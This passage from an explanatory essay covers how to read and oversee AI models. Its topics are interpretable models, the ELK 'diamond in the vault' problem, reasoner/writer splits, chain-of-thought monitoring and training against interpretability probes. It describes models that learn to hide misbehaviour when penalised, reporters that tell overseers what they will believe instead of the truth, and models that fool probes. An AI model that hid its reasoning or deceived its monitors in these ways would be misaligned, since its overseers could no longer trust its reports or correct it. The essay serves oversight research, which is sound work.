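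Rudin also argues that readable models are often as accurate as complicated ones. On tables of data with meaningful columns, the two usually perform about equally well. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 percent of those inputs, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one error, so a simple model may be more accurate in practice. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped people find errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did.

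These examples support the claim better for tables than for language models. When a table has a column for past crimes, someone has already chosen much of the representation. The concept bottleneck for knee X-rays had a similar advantage, because radiologists had already chosen its concepts. Nobody has a list of concepts like that for general text. Sparse weights don't need one, but they take a lot of compute.

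Her point that explanations must be wrong is also weaker when the inspection head has a narrow task. A probe that detects harmful requests doesn't need to reproduce the rest of the model, and developers can measure how often it errs. It would still miss any danger that nobody had thought to look for.

### The case for a separate reader

The practical argument for separation is that developers can add a reader to the best model they have, and can improve or replace the reader without retraining the model. They can also use several readers that make different mistakes. Developers of a concept bottleneck, by contrast, have to choose its concepts before training.

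The other argument is that penalising a bad inspection report can train the model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The inspection loss falls either way, but if the behaviour earns task reward, only giving it up raises the task loss. Researchers who penalised models for reasoning about misbehaviour have found that the models could stop mentioning it and still misbehave.

This argument applies to some shared representations more than others. Weight-sparse training restricts the form of a computation but doesn't reward any particular content, so it doesn't reward a model for concealing a plan. Penalizing reasoning that sounds dishonest, however, rewards concealment. Developers who want a shared representation therefore have reason to make it readable by constraining its structure rather than by rewarding particular content.

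### The diamond in the vault

Stopping the gradient removes the training pressure on the body to mislead the reader, but the reader may still learn to report the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem using an imaginary vault. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory.

An AI system guards a diamond by operating the vault's machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's view of the vault and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good either because the diamond is safe or because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the trick.

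The obvious solution is to train a second head, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's activations. People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. On those cases, a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, would do as well as a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

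| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters have the same loss. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator gets a lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

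#### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a plausible situation where it would fail. They want a method that works no matter how the predictor represents the world, so one counterexample rules out a proposal.

| Remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
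| The person who planned a fake theft labels it | The planner knows about a trick that observers would miss | The reporter simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of |
| AI assistants teach people more about the world | People can label cases they could not have understood alone | The predictor may learn things more cheaply than anyone can explain them |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person requires a whole model of human beliefs | Translating from a huge predictor may be even more complicated |
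| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse work that the predictor has done | Working out what a person would believe may be quick in the training cases |
| Penalise reading the last steps of the prediction | A translator needs to know about the theft, not the final video | Sometimes what people will believe is settled before what is true |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across similar cases | A simulator's story changes when tampering becomes invisible | The reporter may learn to keep its false stories consistent |

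The fifth remedy, a reporter that answers as early as possible, can fail in a hypothetical case where a robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, the predictor can be used to predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. The reporter would then answer that the diamond is safe.

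"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers having people adopt the predictor's own model of the world. In its example, the predictor forecasts video of a vault that holds a diamond, but its model might not contain diamonds. It might represent what is at each point in space, so translation would mean checking every point in the vault. Or it might use concepts that have no simple relation to ours, and then people would have excellent predictions of the video but still no way to label the diamond's location.

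In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One proposal used a series of robberies in which a false screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until it rises between two frames. The world changes very little between the last robbery in which the camera captures the screen rising and the first in which it doesn't, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise sudden changes in the answer. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change in the predictor's state but a large change in the world it describes, so an honest reporter would also incur the penalty.

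In another proposal, researchers test the reporter by making the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the answer to one question, rerunning the later steps, and checking how the other answers change. If the change makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone, its answers about an alarm under the diamond should change too. ARC gave this idea a prize, which meant only that it overcame the counterexamples already published.

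#### What has happened since

The ARC report gave Christiano's estimate of perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, presents a later project on the problem. It describes the usual way to find out what a model knows as some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

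Activation oracles, which also train on questions with known answers, are close to a practical version of the reporter. The evidence on such readers is mixed. Oracles could name some secrets that weren't in the text, but the written descriptions in Denamganaï's experiment left out a hint's influence on the answer. Neither result shows how such a reader would behave on a model that understood the world much better than its trainers.

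ARC's conditions also rule out some of the other designs. A solution must run about as fast as the original model, perform about as well and need about as much training. Today's weight-sparse networks are far from meeting these conditions.

Even if a bottleneck did not hurt task performance, it would not solve the problem. Suppose the predictor had to compute its video from a score named "diamond in the vault", which people had labelled only in clear cases. A score that tracked whether the diamond was visible on camera would fit those labels equally well and would predict the video better. The prediction would depend on this score, but anyone who trusted the score's name would still be misled.

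### Separating the reasoner from the writer

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, has proposed a design that uses three models to reason in text. The first reads the question and writes the reasoning. The second, which doesn't learn during training, rewords the reasoning to keep its meaning but not its exact phrasing. The third reads the question and the reworded reasoning, then writes the answer that users see.

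Using one model to reason and another to write the answer is meant to let the reasoner work without pressure to sound polite or reassuring. If one model does both jobs, training it to improve its answers also changes the weights that produce its reasoning, so it may learn to leave the same things out of both. With two models, developers can reward the reasoner only for leading to correct answers and the writer for presentation. If they train both on the same score, the reasoner could still learn to omit things that would lower the score if the writer repeated them.

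Kim and Lee also divide the work between two models, a solver and a translator, but in their design people check the translator's text. In Kokotajlo's design, users read the writer's answer while overseers read the original reasoning. The answer depends on that reasoning, as it would on a shared representation, but as with a stopped gradient, no part of the reward depends on how the reasoning looks.

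The combination is attractive but less secure than a bottleneck, because the writer also receives the question and could answer it without using the reasoning. The reasoner can also leave steps out of its written reasoning. Training several models takes more resources, and the model that rewords the reasoning can limit performance if it can't interpret it correctly.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

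Researchers at competing companies support keeping written reasoning open to inspection. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* includes contributions from Kokotajlo and researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

Carrying this out has been harder. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a technical error gave Anthropic's reward system access to the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, smaller error also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research therefore trusts these models' reasoning less, and says OpenAI appears to have avoided the problem. But it doesn't think these accidents are the main reason Claude models write out less of their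 reasoning than OpenAI's do. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the reasoning.

Checking a random sample of 100 episodes would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the sample has a more than 99.9 percent chance of including at least one faulty episode. If only one episode in 10,000 is faulty, the chance is about 1 percent. For rarer faults, Redwood suggests an automatic test in which developers change only the reasoning in a recorded episode and see whether the reward changes. If it does, μ isn't really zero.

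Other researchers want to use readers in training deliberately. In February 2026, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposed using such tools to choose what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech should learn the maths but not the speech. Goodfire accepts that naive versions of this teach a model to fool the probe, so in its experiments on reducing false statements, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training wrote text, the frozen copy processed it, and the probe read the copy's activations.

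When the probe reads a frozen copy, it never sees the activations of the model being trained, so the model can improve its reward only by changing its text. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of training tokens and that the probe still worked on the trained model. These are the company's own results for one kind of error, and they don't show that the method would work for deception, where a model might write text that also misleads the copy.

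*goodfire and training on interpretability* discusses the worry that training on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that developers may have no better option, because editing a network's internals directly is much harder than detecting something in them. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with critics of the straightforward version of this training for language models, but supports research on other versions. It compares them to the human brain, where just believing that a distant friend is happy can be rewarding.

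Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This would help if the tools fail in different ways. If both depend on the same direction in the activations, training against one could disable the other, so developers would also have to test whether the tools are independent.

### Tests that could decide between the designs

The usual test of a report is to change the inspected part and see whether the answer changes as expected. The payment system passes this test when an auditor will review a false invoice, because it refuses the invoice but pays it if "no match" is changed to "match". This shows that the reported fact affects the answer, but does not rule out that other facts affect it too.

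A second intervention keeps the report fixed and changes everything else. Suppose the reader reports u·h, where u is a direction of length 1. Take the activations h₁ and h₂ from two inputs and build

h′ = h₂ + (u·h₁ − u·h₂)·u

The combination h′ has the report of the first input and everything else from the second. If running the model on h′ instead of h₁ changes the answer, something outside the report affects it. In the payment system, if an audited invoice kept its own report but took everything else from an unaudited invoice, the system would pay it even though the report stayed at "no match". In a true bottleneck, this swap could not change the answer, because the answer is computed only from the report.

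Such mixtures may be unlike anything the model normally computes, in which case its response to them may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs. Gauderis and colleagues note that tests on ordinary data and tests on interventions establish different kinds of faithfulness, so researchers should report both.

Researchers can't tell from interventions whether a score means what its name suggests. To find out, they need cases where appearance and truth differ and where they know the truth, perhaps from a second camera that the labellers never see. They also have to score these cases separately, because if invisible tampering occurs in 1 percent of cases, a perfect human simulator is right 99 percent of the time overall but wrong in every case of tampering. Even if the reader passed this test, researchers still wouldn't know how it handles tricks that they can't recognise themselves.

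Researchers could also test the argument about pressure by training the same model with μ at zero and at several higher values, using the same computing budget each time. They would need to measure actual misbehaviour separately from reported misbehaviour. If reports fell from 20 percent of cases to 2 but actual misbehaviour fell only from 20 percent to 15, the pressure would mostly have hidden misbehaviour rather than reduced it. If both fell together, and a second reader not used in training agreed, the case for stopping the gradient would be much weaker.
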